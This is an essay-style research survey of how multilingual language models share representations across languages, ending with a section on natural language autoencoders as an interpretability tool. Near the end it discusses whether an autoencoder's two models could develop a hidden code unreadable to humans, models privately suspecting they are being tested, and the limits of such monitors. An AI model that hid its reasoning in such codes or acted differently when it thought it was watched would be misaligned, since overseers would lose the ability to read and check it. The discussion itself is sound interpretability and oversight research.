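| Italian | 0.249 | 0.0000009 | 0.052 |
| Hindi | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| Romanised Hindi | 0.174 | 0.090 | 0.187 |

Forgetting spread easily from English to Spanish and Italian but much less from Hindi to English. From English to Hindi it reached 0.040, which is below the threshold but far above the value before unlearning (less than 10⁻¹⁶). Some of that apparent forgetting may be general damage, because the model's score on general abilities in Hindi also fell by about 31%.

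The romanised versions change the script but not the language. If the model stored the facts separately for Hindi, the script shouldn't affect whether forgetting in English spreads to them. But forgetting in English passed the threshold for romanised Hindi and not for Hindi in its own script, which suggests that part of the barrier is in how the model reads or writes the words. The test can't separate reading from writing because the questions and answers both change script. The difference between scripts was much smaller in Llama 4, with values of 0.085 for Hindi in its own script and 0.095 for romanised Hindi, both just below the threshold.

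Lizzo and Heck then divided the directions found with UNLEARN into a part shared by all the languages and a remainder for each one. Removing the shared part made the model forget the facts in every language. Removing one language's remainder made it forget them almost only in that language, and modestly reduced its general ability in that language. They take this as causal evidence for an interlingua with small language-specific additions.

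The effect of the common part is less surprising than it sounds, since the method had already identified those directions as important for the facts in every language. The effect of the remainders is more informative because it suggests that recalling a fact in Hindi requires both a shared part and a part specific to Hindi. The Hindi part could link Hindi wording to a shared fact, in which case the failure is one of input or output, or it could belong to a separate Hindi copy of the fact. To tell these apart, an experimenter could teach a model a fact only in English, remove the Hindi part, and ask about the fact in Hindi. If the model then fails, the Hindi part can't be a copy learned from Hindi text.

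### Reasoning in strong and weak languages

Liu and colleagues measured how much of a mathematical problem a model can solve before it writes out the solution. They gave R1-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason in writing, school problems in 11 languages and made it reason in the language of the problem. They then cut the written reasoning off at different points and asked for the answer immediately. If a(r) is the accuracy after a fraction r of the reasoning, and g(r) is the share of correct cases in which the answer has already appeared in the text, then

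latent reasoning score = ∫ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr

with r running from 0 to 1. At a point where the model is right 60% of the time and has already written the answer in a quarter of those cases, the contribution is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

| | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over all cut-off points | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
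| Latent reasoning score | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning is much weaker in languages with little training text. But the latent reasoning score also falls when a model is simply less accurate. Dividing the second row by the first gives 0.71 for English, 0.79 for Swahili and 0.77 for Telugu. The model solved fewer problems in Swahili than in English, but when it did solve one, it was at least as likely to do so before writing the answer down. The same caveat applies to harder competition problems, where the latent reasoning score was 0.06 in English and zero in Swahili, because accuracy was low there too.

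Some of these answers came from memory. When the researchers changed a number in problems that the model had solved without any written reasoning, it still gave the old answer 32% of the time in English and 37% in Swahili, though the old answer was still correct for about a tenth of the changed problems. The model also solved more than 80% of reworded problems in both languages, so memory of the exact wording can't explain most of its success.

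An output failure is unlikely here because the answer is a numeral, which is the same in every language. The model could lack the reasoning skill in Swahili, or fail to turn the Swahili problem into a form that its usual reasoning can handle. The correct numeral rose steadily through the layers in a way that looked similar in all the languages, which favours the second explanation, an input failure. The model's activations also favour it. In Thai, they were more similar to those for the English version when the model solved the problem than when it didn't. In Swahili, they were less similar to English in both cases. This is only a correlation, and patching activations from the English run into the Swahili one would be a more direct test.

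Results from Bajpai and colleagues suggest that newer models have largely overcome this failure on school mathematics, including in Swahili, Telugu and Bengali. These models still need more written reasoning in languages other than English, about 5% more for Gemini models on these problems and 15–20% more on most others.

### Changing only the language of written thinking

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, kept the question and the answer in English and changed only the language the model reasoned in. They set this language by starting the reasoning with a short phrase in it. Each model answered 100 open-ended questions 15 times, and a classifier counted how many answers were really different.

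When Qwen3-8B reasoned in English, 28.6% of its answers were distinct, or about four out of 15. The figure was 29.0% in Chinese, 41.3% in Hebrew and 43.7% when it used a different language each time. Answer quality, as rated by another model, hardly changed (96.8 out of 100 for English and 95.5 for Hebrew). Answers varied more when models reasoned in languages whose activations were further from those for English, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88 across four models.

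This can be explained without any of the three failures. The model read the same question and answered in the same language each time, so the difference must come from the intermediate text. A reasoning model reads its own text as it continues, and Hebrew words may lead to different associations even if later layers interpret them through a common code. If the text merely recorded entirely language-free thinking, changing its language should make little difference.

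Xu and Zhang also found that the languages occupied separate regions in every layer, but they didn't subtract each language's mean, so constant offsets between the languages could account for the separation.

The scatter that makes facts less reliable in weaker languages may contribute to the extra variety, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. Xu and Zhang gave Qwen3-8B questions from a survey of values and scored how evenly its answers were spread over the options, from 0 to 100. The score was 40 when the model reasoned in English, 39 when they increased the randomness of its sampling, and 59 when it reasoned in 15 languages. Since more randomness alone didn't raise the score, the languages probably favour different answers.

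### Answers that should differ

It is sometimes reasonable for a model to give different answers in different languages. A Japanese speaker who asks about "our country" probably means Japan, and questions about values have no single correct answer. A model's culture neurons may help it associate a language with a culture, and it can be right to use that association. Goldman and colleagues avoided the problem by specifying the context in each question. For example, they changed a Hebrew question about the television series "Survivor" to ask about the Israeli version. They also dropped questions about the meaning of a word in the source language.

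The date of an event, by contrast, doesn't depend on who asks. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, and asked the same question in both languages. The facts were in the prompt, and the team removed questions that a model could answer from memory, so the models' stored knowledge had little effect on their answers.

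When only the non-English article contained the fact, the closed models, such as GPT-5.5, did about equally well whichever language the question was in. Three smaller open models did 12 to 18 percentage points worse when the question was in English, so they failed to use information across languages even when it was available. The drop was largest in Aya-Expanse, which its developers had trained specifically for multilingual use.

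The team then changed the English article to contradict the other one, for instance by giving a different date. The models now tended to follow whichever article was in the language of the question. Ki and colleagues argue that a model should point out such a conflict, and that users shouldn't get different facts because of the language they speak. This failure of judgement isn't evidence that the facts are in separate codes, because a model could represent both dates in the same form, along with the language each came from, and still prefer the source that matches the question.

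## Why shared representations form

Multilingual BERT and most LLMs largely give translations similar vectors in their middle layers, though nobody trained them to do so. Researchers have offered four explanations. Languages share words and word pieces, which could link their vocabularies. A model has limited parameters, so it may save capacity by using the same ones for several languages. The training text contains unlabelled translations. And languages may have similar structures, partly because people use them to describe the same world. If one of these is the main cause, removing it should weaken the sharing.

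### Shared vocabulary

Names, numbers and borrowed words occur in many languages, and a model gives each shared token a single input vector. These tokens might pull the rest of the two languages' vocabularies into the same space. To test this, K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, shifted every character of the English Wikipedia to a different code, creating a "Fake-English" that kept the grammar and vocabulary of English but shared no word pieces with any other language. They trained encoders on two languages at a time, taught them in English or Fake-English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them in Spanish, Hindi and Russian. Removing the shared word pieces lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.4 points. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, found a similar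 loss, averaging 1.1 points, for French, Russian and Chinese.

Later work on decoder-only models contradicts this. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained models about the size of the smallest GPT-2 on English and one other language, and varied which tokens the two languages had in common. They then trained the models on the same kind of sentence judgements in English. These are the percentages correct in the other language, where guessing would give 33%:

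| Tokens in common | Spanish | Turkish | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that naturally overlap | 74.6 | 49.5 | 63.3 | 61.3 |
| Only those with similar meanings | 74.0 | 56.1 | 60.4 | 61.1 |
| Only those with different meanings | 74.6 | 52.3 | 55.9 | 49.4 |
| None | 42.7 | 37.8 | 36.4 | 32.9 |

Removing all common tokens hardly changed accuracy in English, so the models had learned English, but they couldn't transfer the task to the other language. Their middle-layer vectors still matched slightly by meaning across the two languages, but not enough for transfer. Common tokens helped even when their meanings differed between the languages. However, the model gave such tokens similar vectors in both languages, which distorted the vector space when the languages were more distant.

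It isn't clear why the encoders managed without common tokens and these models didn't. Size probably isn't the reason, since Wu and colleagues' encoders were smaller. An encoder uses the context on both sides of a masked word, which may make it easier to learn that two words play the same role. Kallini and colleagues leave open whether longer training would help. On current evidence, common tokens aren't strictly necessary, but some models seem to depend on them heavily.

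### Shared parameters and limited capacity

Wu and colleagues also gave each language its own copy of some layers. In an encoder with eight layers, separating the bottom three lowered the score on the sentence judgements by 3.4 points, and separating the bottom six lowered it by 22.6. The score for Chinese fell from 68.3% to 37.4%, close to guessing. The researchers suggest that a model learns similarly shaped representations for different languages, and can save capacity by lining them up.

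The experiment shows that common parameters matter, but it doesn't show that models share representations because capacity is scarce. If that were the reason, larger models should have less need to share. Yet K and colleagues found that deeper encoders with more parameters transferred better between languages, and Chen and colleagues found relatively more shared neurons in newer LLMs. Neither result is decisive, because a more capable model also learns each language better. But sharing is useful even when capacity is plentiful. If a layer receives French sentences in the same form as English ones, the model can apply everything that layer has learned from English text to French without relearning it from French examples.

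### Translations hidden in the training text

Some web pages contain the same text in two languages. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how such pages affect multilingual models by training models with 1.35 billion parameters from scratch on English and either French, German or Spanish. About 2% of the text was in documents that mixed the two languages. Of these documents, 14% contained translations, such as theses with abstracts in two languages. Another 72% switched between languages without translating, and the rest combined unrelated material.

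| Training text | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Everything | 22.3 |
| Without mixed-language documents | 9.8 |
| The same, with translations put back | 20.2 |
| The same, with language-switching documents put back | 12.4 |

Most of the models' ability to translate came from less than half a percent of their training text. Models trained without that text kept the gist but lost detail. The English-German one, for example, left out "immediately" when it translated "The students should receive a grant immediately", and it changed a man's "kids" to his "family".

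Other abilities declined much less. Accuracy at answering questions across languages fell by about 10% on average, and scores for understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4%. Shao and colleagues report that removing the mixed documents disrupted the match between individual words but largely preserved the match between whole sentences. They conclude that cross-lingual understanding doesn't require bilingual text.

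The match between sentences is better evidence for this conclusion than the reasoning scores, because a model that has read 60 billion tokens of French can probably answer many French reasoning questions without using anything it learned from English. The filter worked on whole documents, so it may have missed foreign words and short quotations inside otherwise monolingual text. Still, the result suggests that hidden translations mainly strengthen a correspondence that forms without them. It also supports Brinton and colleagues' caution about their Xhosa experiment, where unmatched text improved translation in models that had probably already seen translations.

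### When shared concepts appear

If a model first learned a separate code for each language and merged them later to save capacity, its early checkpoints should show separate codes. *When Meanings Meet* tests this on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. Following Dumas and colleagues, the researchers averaged each noun's activations over dozens of pairs of other languages at every checkpoint. They then patched the average for one noun into a prompt asking for the translation of another. For example, they patched the average for "mill" into a prompt asking for the French word for "skirt", and the patch succeeded if the model wrote the whole French word for "mill". The usual test is less strict and checks only whether the first token becomes more likely.

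For most language pairs and checkpoints, the patched model produced the right word about as often as when it was asked to translate that word, or more often. The researchers conclude that shared concepts emerge early and are then refined. Activations from English prompts at first gave better results than the multilingual average when the output was in English, but they did no better when it was in Chinese or Russian. This counts against a long stage in which the model has only English concepts.

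The first checkpoint came early in the run, after roughly 48 billion of 4 trillion tokens, but that is already about a third of all the training that Shao and colleagues gave their models. A brief stage of separate codes could have ended by then. The comparison was also with the model's own translations, which were poor at the start, so the result shows that usable shared concepts appear about as soon as the model can translate, not that they were good from the beginning.

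The output language mattered more than the input language. Patching helped most when the output was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian. English made up half of the training text in the first phase, Chinese 3–4% and Russian 2–3%. The input language mattered much less than in ordinary translation, as we'd expect if the patch replaces the step of interpreting the input. The model mostly failed to translate Swahili and Welsh, which weren't in its training data. Cantonese wasn't in the data either, but the model handled it fairly well, probably because Cantonese resembles Mandarin.

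In the last tenth of training, EuroLLM's developers replaced parallel text centred on English with text aligned across many languages. Translation then improved, especially for languages with less data, such as Estonian and Finnish. The researchers suggest that the new parallel text caused the improvement. But the developers also raised the share of books, Wikipedia and other high-quality text from 9% to 34% at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

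When native speakers examined the outputs, they found that some apparent gains from patching were changes in behaviour:

| Word to translate into English | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| French "avocat" | avocado | attorney |
| Spanish "mañana" | morning | tomorrow |
| French "tour" | tour (copied) | tower |

The French word "avocat" means both "avocado" and "attorney", and the reference list gave "attorney" as the translation. Few other languages use one word for both, so averaging representations across many languages leaves only the meaning they share. Patching in this average makes the input less ambiguous without making the model a better translator. A patched score above the ordinary one can therefore overstate the quality of the shared concepts. Many of the errors were near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt", so the averages often contained part of the right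 meaning even when the model chose the wrong word.

The same method gave similar results in two larger models. Apertus-8B had usable shared concepts at its first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. Shared concepts developed more gradually in OLMo-2-7B, whose developers intended to use only English text, presumably because other languages entered its training data only by accident.

### Models trained on one language each

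The most direct way to test the fourth explanation is to remove everything a multilingual model could use to connect its languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared models each trained on only one language. Most came from the Goldfish family, with 12 layers, 125 million parameters and up to 1,000 megabytes of text per language. The models had the same architecture but different vocabularies, parameter values and training text. An audit found that the text used for the eight main languages other than English contained at most 0.1% English.

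The researchers first compared the models' vectors for parallel sentences using CKA, the index that compares the similarities within one set of vectors with those within another. Across all 36 pairs of nine languages, CKA averaged 0.78 in the last layer. When they shuffled one model's sentences so they no longer matched their translations, the average fell to 0.17. The gap grew with the amount of training text. Five larger models from different research groups, trained on English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, also showed the gap (0.71 against 0.18).

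Zhou and colleagues found that languages with similar grammar had more similar representations, with a correlation of −0.64 between syntactic distance and CKA. This suggests that shared representations come partly from the structure of language, and not only from the world it describes. But speakers of related languages also tend to live near one another and write about similar things, and the study didn't try to separate these influences. K and colleagues had earlier found a related effect. When they scrambled word order during training, accuracy in Hindi fell from 59.6% to 43.1%, though scrambling also makes each language harder to learn.

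CKA doesn't supply a map between the two sets of vectors, so the researchers found one with orthogonal Procrustes alignment. Let row i of X be the English model's vector for sentence i, and row i of Y the French model's vector for its translation. The method looks for the matrix W that solves

minimise ‖XW − Y‖² subject to WᵀW = I

The condition allows W to rotate or reflect the vectors but not to stretch them, so all distances and angles within the English set stay the same. If XᵀY = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation (either of which may include a reflection), the solution is

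W = UVᵀ

The solution drops the stretches and keeps the rest. In the earlier invented example, the English model had "dog" at (1, 0) and "cat" at (0, 1), and the French model had "chien" at (0, 1) and "chat" at (−1, 0). The formula gives a W with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), a quarter turn that rotates each English word's vector onto that of its translation.

The team fitted W on about 4,000 sentence pairs and tested it on about 1,000 others. For 88.7% of the test sentences, the nearest vector in the other model belonged to the right translation. Without the rotation, the figure was 0.2%. Maps that could also stretch the space came closer to the target vectors on average, but led to the right translation only about 81% of the time. The team suggests that stretching distorts the angles the search depends on.

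The match is still far from exact. In layer 8, the total error after rotation was 79–93% as large as the target vectors for the four pairs the team examined. Most of this error lay in directions where the target vectors vary little. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model may not use these directions. But a later layer can give a large weight to a direction with little variation, so we can't tell from the geometry alone whether the model uses them.

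They therefore tested the rotation by patching. For example, they gave the English model "The capital of France is", rotated its activations at "France", and inserted them into a German model reading the same sentence about another country. They also did this with French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models, using 30 countries, which gave 870 combinations per language. They used the rotation fitted on whole sentences, with no further training.

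A patch counted as a success if it raised the log-probability of the inserted country's capital:

log p(inserted capital, after) − log p(inserted capital, before) > 0

| Vector inserted | Successes |
|---|---|
| The receiving model's own vector for the other country | 76–98% |
| The English vector, rotated | 66–85% |
| A random vector with the same overall statistics | About 50% |
| The English vector, not rotated | Below 50% |

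This measure records the direction of the change, but not its size or whether the answer changed. Suppose the German model, asked about Japan, gives "Tokio" a probability of 60% and "Paris" 0.1%. If inserting "France" raises "Paris" to 0.2%, the patch counts as a success, even though the model would still answer "Tokio". So would a patch that raised both capitals but raised "Tokio" more. The team excluded one of the more flexible maps from its main results because it did this. The score covers only the first piece of the answer, and for each language the team reported results from the starting layer that worked best. The paper says the patch "flips the prediction", but this score can't establish that.

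For the English and German models, the team also tested other kinds of facts with a fixed starting layer:

| Fact | German model's own vector (%) | Rotated English vector (%) | Random vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | 97.6 | 79.7 | 48.5 |
| City → country | 96.2 | 74.7 | 43.3 |
| Landmark → city | 76.7 | 60.7 | 38.9 |
| Country → continent | 87.9 | 53.3 | 5.3 |

The rotated vector did better than a random one every time. In the last row, random vectors nearly always made the inserted continent less likely, so 50% isn't always the right baseline. The gap between the last two columns is more informative than the success rate alone. It shows that a direction learned from one language's text can influence how a separately trained model recalls a fact, which a similarity score can't show.

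The experiment removes shared tokens, shared parameters and parallel text within a single model's training data, so languages can be aligned without them. It doesn't separate the structure of language from similarities in what people write about. For example, two models could have been trained on the same books, each in a different language.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues present their results as support for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, neural networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. If so, models trained on different languages should also converge, and better models should converge more. The Goldfish models seem to fit both predictions.

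The general hypothesis is in dispute, however. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that CKA rises with the number of dimensions even for unrelated vectors, and that picking the best-matching pair of layers favours deeper models. They correct for both by shuffling the data many times, finding a threshold τ that unrelated data rarely exceeds, and rescaling the score s:

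corrected score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

They applied this to models of images and text. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. But the correlation stayed at about 0.85 when similarity was measured by how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. They conclude that models' representations are becoming more alike in which things are close together, but not in how far apart they are.

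This criticism only slightly weakens the Goldfish result, which comes from comparing matched and shuffled sentences in models of the same size, without searching for the best layers. Using 0.17 as a rough threshold lowers 0.78 to about 0.73.

Another problem is that the neighbour measure depends on the number of items compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increases the number of image-text pairs from 1,024 to a million and finds that the advantage of better language models becomes much weaker. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 items but the closest 0.001% of a million, so agreeing on them requires much finer distinctions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that agreement stays stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the data. The success of the rotation between languages at finding translations similarly fell from 88.7% to 77.5% when the candidates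 also included the sentences used to fit it, roughly five times as many. Models therefore seem to agree on the broad arrangement of meanings more than on fine differences.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that this agreement isn't only local. They linked all the items in each model into one network with the smallest possible total link length, and found that the networks of better models shared more links. Agreement was weaker when the link lengths also had to match. These findings don't explain why models converge, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) observes that researchers still disagree about what the models are converging on.

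A finding from October 2026 is more directly about languages. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, grouped a model's activations into clusters, which they treat as concepts, and measured how far English sentences and their Mandarin translations used the same ones. If p_c and q_c are the shares of the two sentences' activations in cluster c, the overlap is

overlap = Σ min(p_c, q_c)

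They subtracted the overlap for mismatched sentences and averaged over layers:

| Model | Overlap above mismatched sentences |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.039 |

Specht and colleagues conclude that sharing depends on training and isn't universal, and call this a counterpoint to the Platonic hypothesis. Their conclusion seems right for sharing within one model. But the hypothesis concerns capable models, and GPT-2 learned mainly from English, so we wouldn't expect it to represent Mandarin well in any form. Their finding that Llama and Qwen organise English text rather differently is a stronger objection, since both models handle English well. Sharing declines slightly from the smallest Qwen model to the largest, which fits the idea that models share less when they have more capacity, but the differences are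 small.

The low scores are also consistent with the Goldfish results, where separate English and Chinese models had a CKA of 0.82, against 0.23 for shuffled sentences. CKA ignores rotations and offsets but the cluster measure doesn't, so two languages with the same internal arrangement in different parts of the space could score close to zero on the cluster measure.

### From alignable codes to one shared code

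Two separate models need not orient their vectors the same way, because either would work equally well with a rotated residual stream. The Goldfish models could use each other's vectors only after researchers fitted a rotation, which is not part of either model, on thousands of translated sentences.

A single model needs extra components if it represents two languages in different orientations. Suppose one model used the two invented codes above, with a quarter turn between them, and a later layer detected "cat" with the weights (0, 1). In French, the detector would give 0 for "chat" and 1 for "chien", so it would respond to dogs. The model would need either a second detector for French or an earlier step that rotated French vectors to match the English ones. With that step, one detector would work for both languages, and so would every other layer that used the result.

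Similar structure makes it possible to align two languages by rotation, and shared parameters make that rotation useful to learn, but the model still has to find the right one. The arrangement of the words isn't always enough to identify it. In the example, a reflection that matches "dog" with "chat" and "cat" with "chien" fits the distances equally well. Thousands of words leave fewer such symmetries, but *From Plato to Aristotle* likewise suggests that alignment without matched examples works only if each space contains enough information to identify the correspondence. Shared tokens and translations hidden in the training data could supply the missing information. Their absence may explain why the decoder-only models without shared tokens transferred so badly, and why models trained without translations matched whole sentences better than individual words.

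One could test this account by subtracting each language's mean from its activations, then fitting a Procrustes rotation between English and French within one model at successive checkpoints. If the languages begin with similar arrangements in different orientations, the best rotation should start far from the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and move toward it during training. Removing shared tokens or translations from the training data should slow this movement but leave the two languages almost as easy to align. If the best rotation is already close to the identity when the languages first become alignable, the model never had separate codes to merge.

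## Putting a model's internal states into words

How fully a tool can put an activation into words depends partly on the form of its output. The logit lens gives a ranked list of single tokens, which can break up a concept. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B completes a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. A related lens finds "black" among the top candidates in an intermediate layer, but it can't show whether the activation represents "black hole" or "black coffee". A sparse autoencoder offers larger units, but it can only describe an activation as a sum of the features it has learned, and a person or another model has to label each feature from the texts that activate it most. A free-text description isn't restricted to single tokens or learned features, so it can state a whole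 hypothesis that nobody listed in advance, such as that the user's first language is Russian. However, it can also include things that the activation doesn't contain.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, a team at Anthropic proposed a way to test free-text descriptions, which is to try to recover the activation from the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of models called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). A verbalizer turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor, which sees only the text, turns it back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study. The procedure is:

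1. Run text through the model, record the activation h at one token in a middle-to-late layer, and scale it to a fixed length.
2. Give the verbalizer a prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with h in place of one token's input vector. It writes four or five short passages.
3. Give the description to the reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced h. A learned linear map and offset turn its activation at the last token into a reconstruction, ĥ.
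4. Begin with a warm start, because untrained copies produce nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would need to keep in mind to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style of the warm start. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions.

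If h̄ is the average activation, then

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Var = average of ‖h − h̄‖²

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / Var

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the NLA does no better than always giving the average activation. The score was typically 0.3–0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6–0.8 with reinforcement learning.

This score does not require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the score rose.

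A score of 0.7 means that 30% of the variance is missing, but it doesn't identify the missing part. Suppose the topic of a sentence accounts for 70% of the variance and who did what to whom accounts for 1%. A description that conveyed the topic perfectly and nothing else would score 0.7, but the model couldn't translate "the dog bit the man" without the information in that 1%. The score is also an average, so an NLA could do well on news articles and badly on computer code. It compares vectors, not claims, so a high score doesn't show whether the reconstructor relies on true statements or has learned what this verbalizer tends to write about a given kind of activation. An experimenter could test whether the missing part affects the model's predictions by replacing h with ĥ and measuring how much they change.

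### Descriptions in French and answers in Russian

Because the two models train together, they could develop a hidden code, in which a phrase means one thing to a human reader and something else to the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting finished descriptions and rescoring them. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its passages or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, as we'd expect, since this removes information.

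The French result suggests that the reconstructor doesn't depend on English spelling or on particular English words. A text and its translation share mostly meaning, although names and numbers survive translation too. But the result also depends on the reconstructor being multilingual. It consists of layers from a Claude model and learned its task from English descriptions, so its success with French is cross-lingual transfer. A reconstructor made from an English-only model would probably fail on the same French text, even though the text's meaning would be unchanged.

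The experiment therefore suggests both that the useful content of the descriptions survives translation and that the reconstructor's layers bring the French and English versions close enough for the same final map to work for either. This closeness is further evidence that the two languages share representations, and even that those representations are interchangeable for that map.

Neither conclusion is about whether the descriptions are true, since a false claim is as easy to translate as a true one. A hidden code could also still work after translation if it relied on concepts instead of words. For example, if the two models had come to use any mention of a white jacket as a signal for informal verse, the French "une veste blanche" might work as well as the English phrase.

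The descriptions also helped the team trace a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". The team examined five such transcripts, with switches to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

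The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language, so the team suspected that some training examples were faulty, with a prompt translated into English but an answer still in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

This is good evidence that the descriptions contained real information, because they led to a discovery the team could check without them. It doesn't establish that the model believed the user was Russian, since an activation that only made Russian output more likely might produce the same descriptions. Either way, activations computed from English text contained information about Russian, so the language named in a description may be neither the input language nor the model's latent language.

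An activation oracle is a related tool that answers a question about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answers. The team trained some of its verbalizers further to act as oracles, and these did better than oracles with no earlier training in reading activations. But models first trained only to reproduce the text before the activation often did about as well, with less compute. Rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by 10%. One oracle, when asked about a model's response to a request to bypass electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

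A question can also suggest its own answer. If researchers ask an oracle whether the model represents the user as Russian, a "yes" may only be a plausible guess. The same claim is stronger evidence when a verbalizer produces it unprompted.

### Invented details and unreliable edits

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, give the accuracy of claims in the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6:

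| What the claim was about | Accurate claims |
|---|---|
| The theme of the text | 64% |
| A person, work or other named thing | 28% |
| A specific detail, such as a quotation | 24% |

False claims were usually still related to the text. For instance, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although reconstruction improved. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account for general readers, advises reading descriptions for their themes and confirming any finding with another method.

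A reader can check a claim about the text against the text, but claims about what the model is planning or assuming need a different test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of these by editing descriptions. When Opus 4.6 reached the end of the couplet's first line, the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference, Δ, to the model's activation:

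h ← h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random vector had less effect, so the description identified something that affected the model's choice. However, Opus 4.6's behaviour in this setting was sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

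In Opus 4.6, the rhyme didn't change when the edited reconstruction replaced the activation at the end of the line, instead of a difference being added to that activation. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier work had located the planning. So a vector rebuilt from text can sometimes replace the original, but whether this works depends on the model and the layer.

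### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (October 2026) argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. In their example, a description lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only those words. If someone replaced the interpretation with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score would change only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

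Šekrst and Geld apply this to Anthropic's most prominent use of NLAs, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic reports that descriptions showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of the problems in a standard coding test, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The signs became more common when researchers steered the model towards thinking about tests, and tended to become less common when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use. But they point out that a state representing only the artificial style of the prompt would respond in the same way, so the results don't show that the state is a belief about being tested.

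Their point about the score seems right. The edits with "mouse" and "penalty" only partly address it, because there the evidence came from the model's behaviour, not the reconstruction. Nobody runs such an experiment for most descriptions.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a version of the argument on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each of two descriptions, and the test picked the description whose reconstruction was closer to the real activation. It picked the correct description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent copy with one claim changed, such as "copyright" for "trademark", it picked the correct description only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the standard error was 6.7 points, so this result is hard to distinguish from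 guessing.

The average increase in the reconstruction's error, as an angle, shows why:

| Change to the description | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| One false claim in place of the original | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase with every claim kept | 1.78° |
| Description of another conversation | 23.86° |

The reconstructor responded more to a harmless rewording than to a changed claim. A human reader would have less information than the judge in this test, which had access to the real activation.

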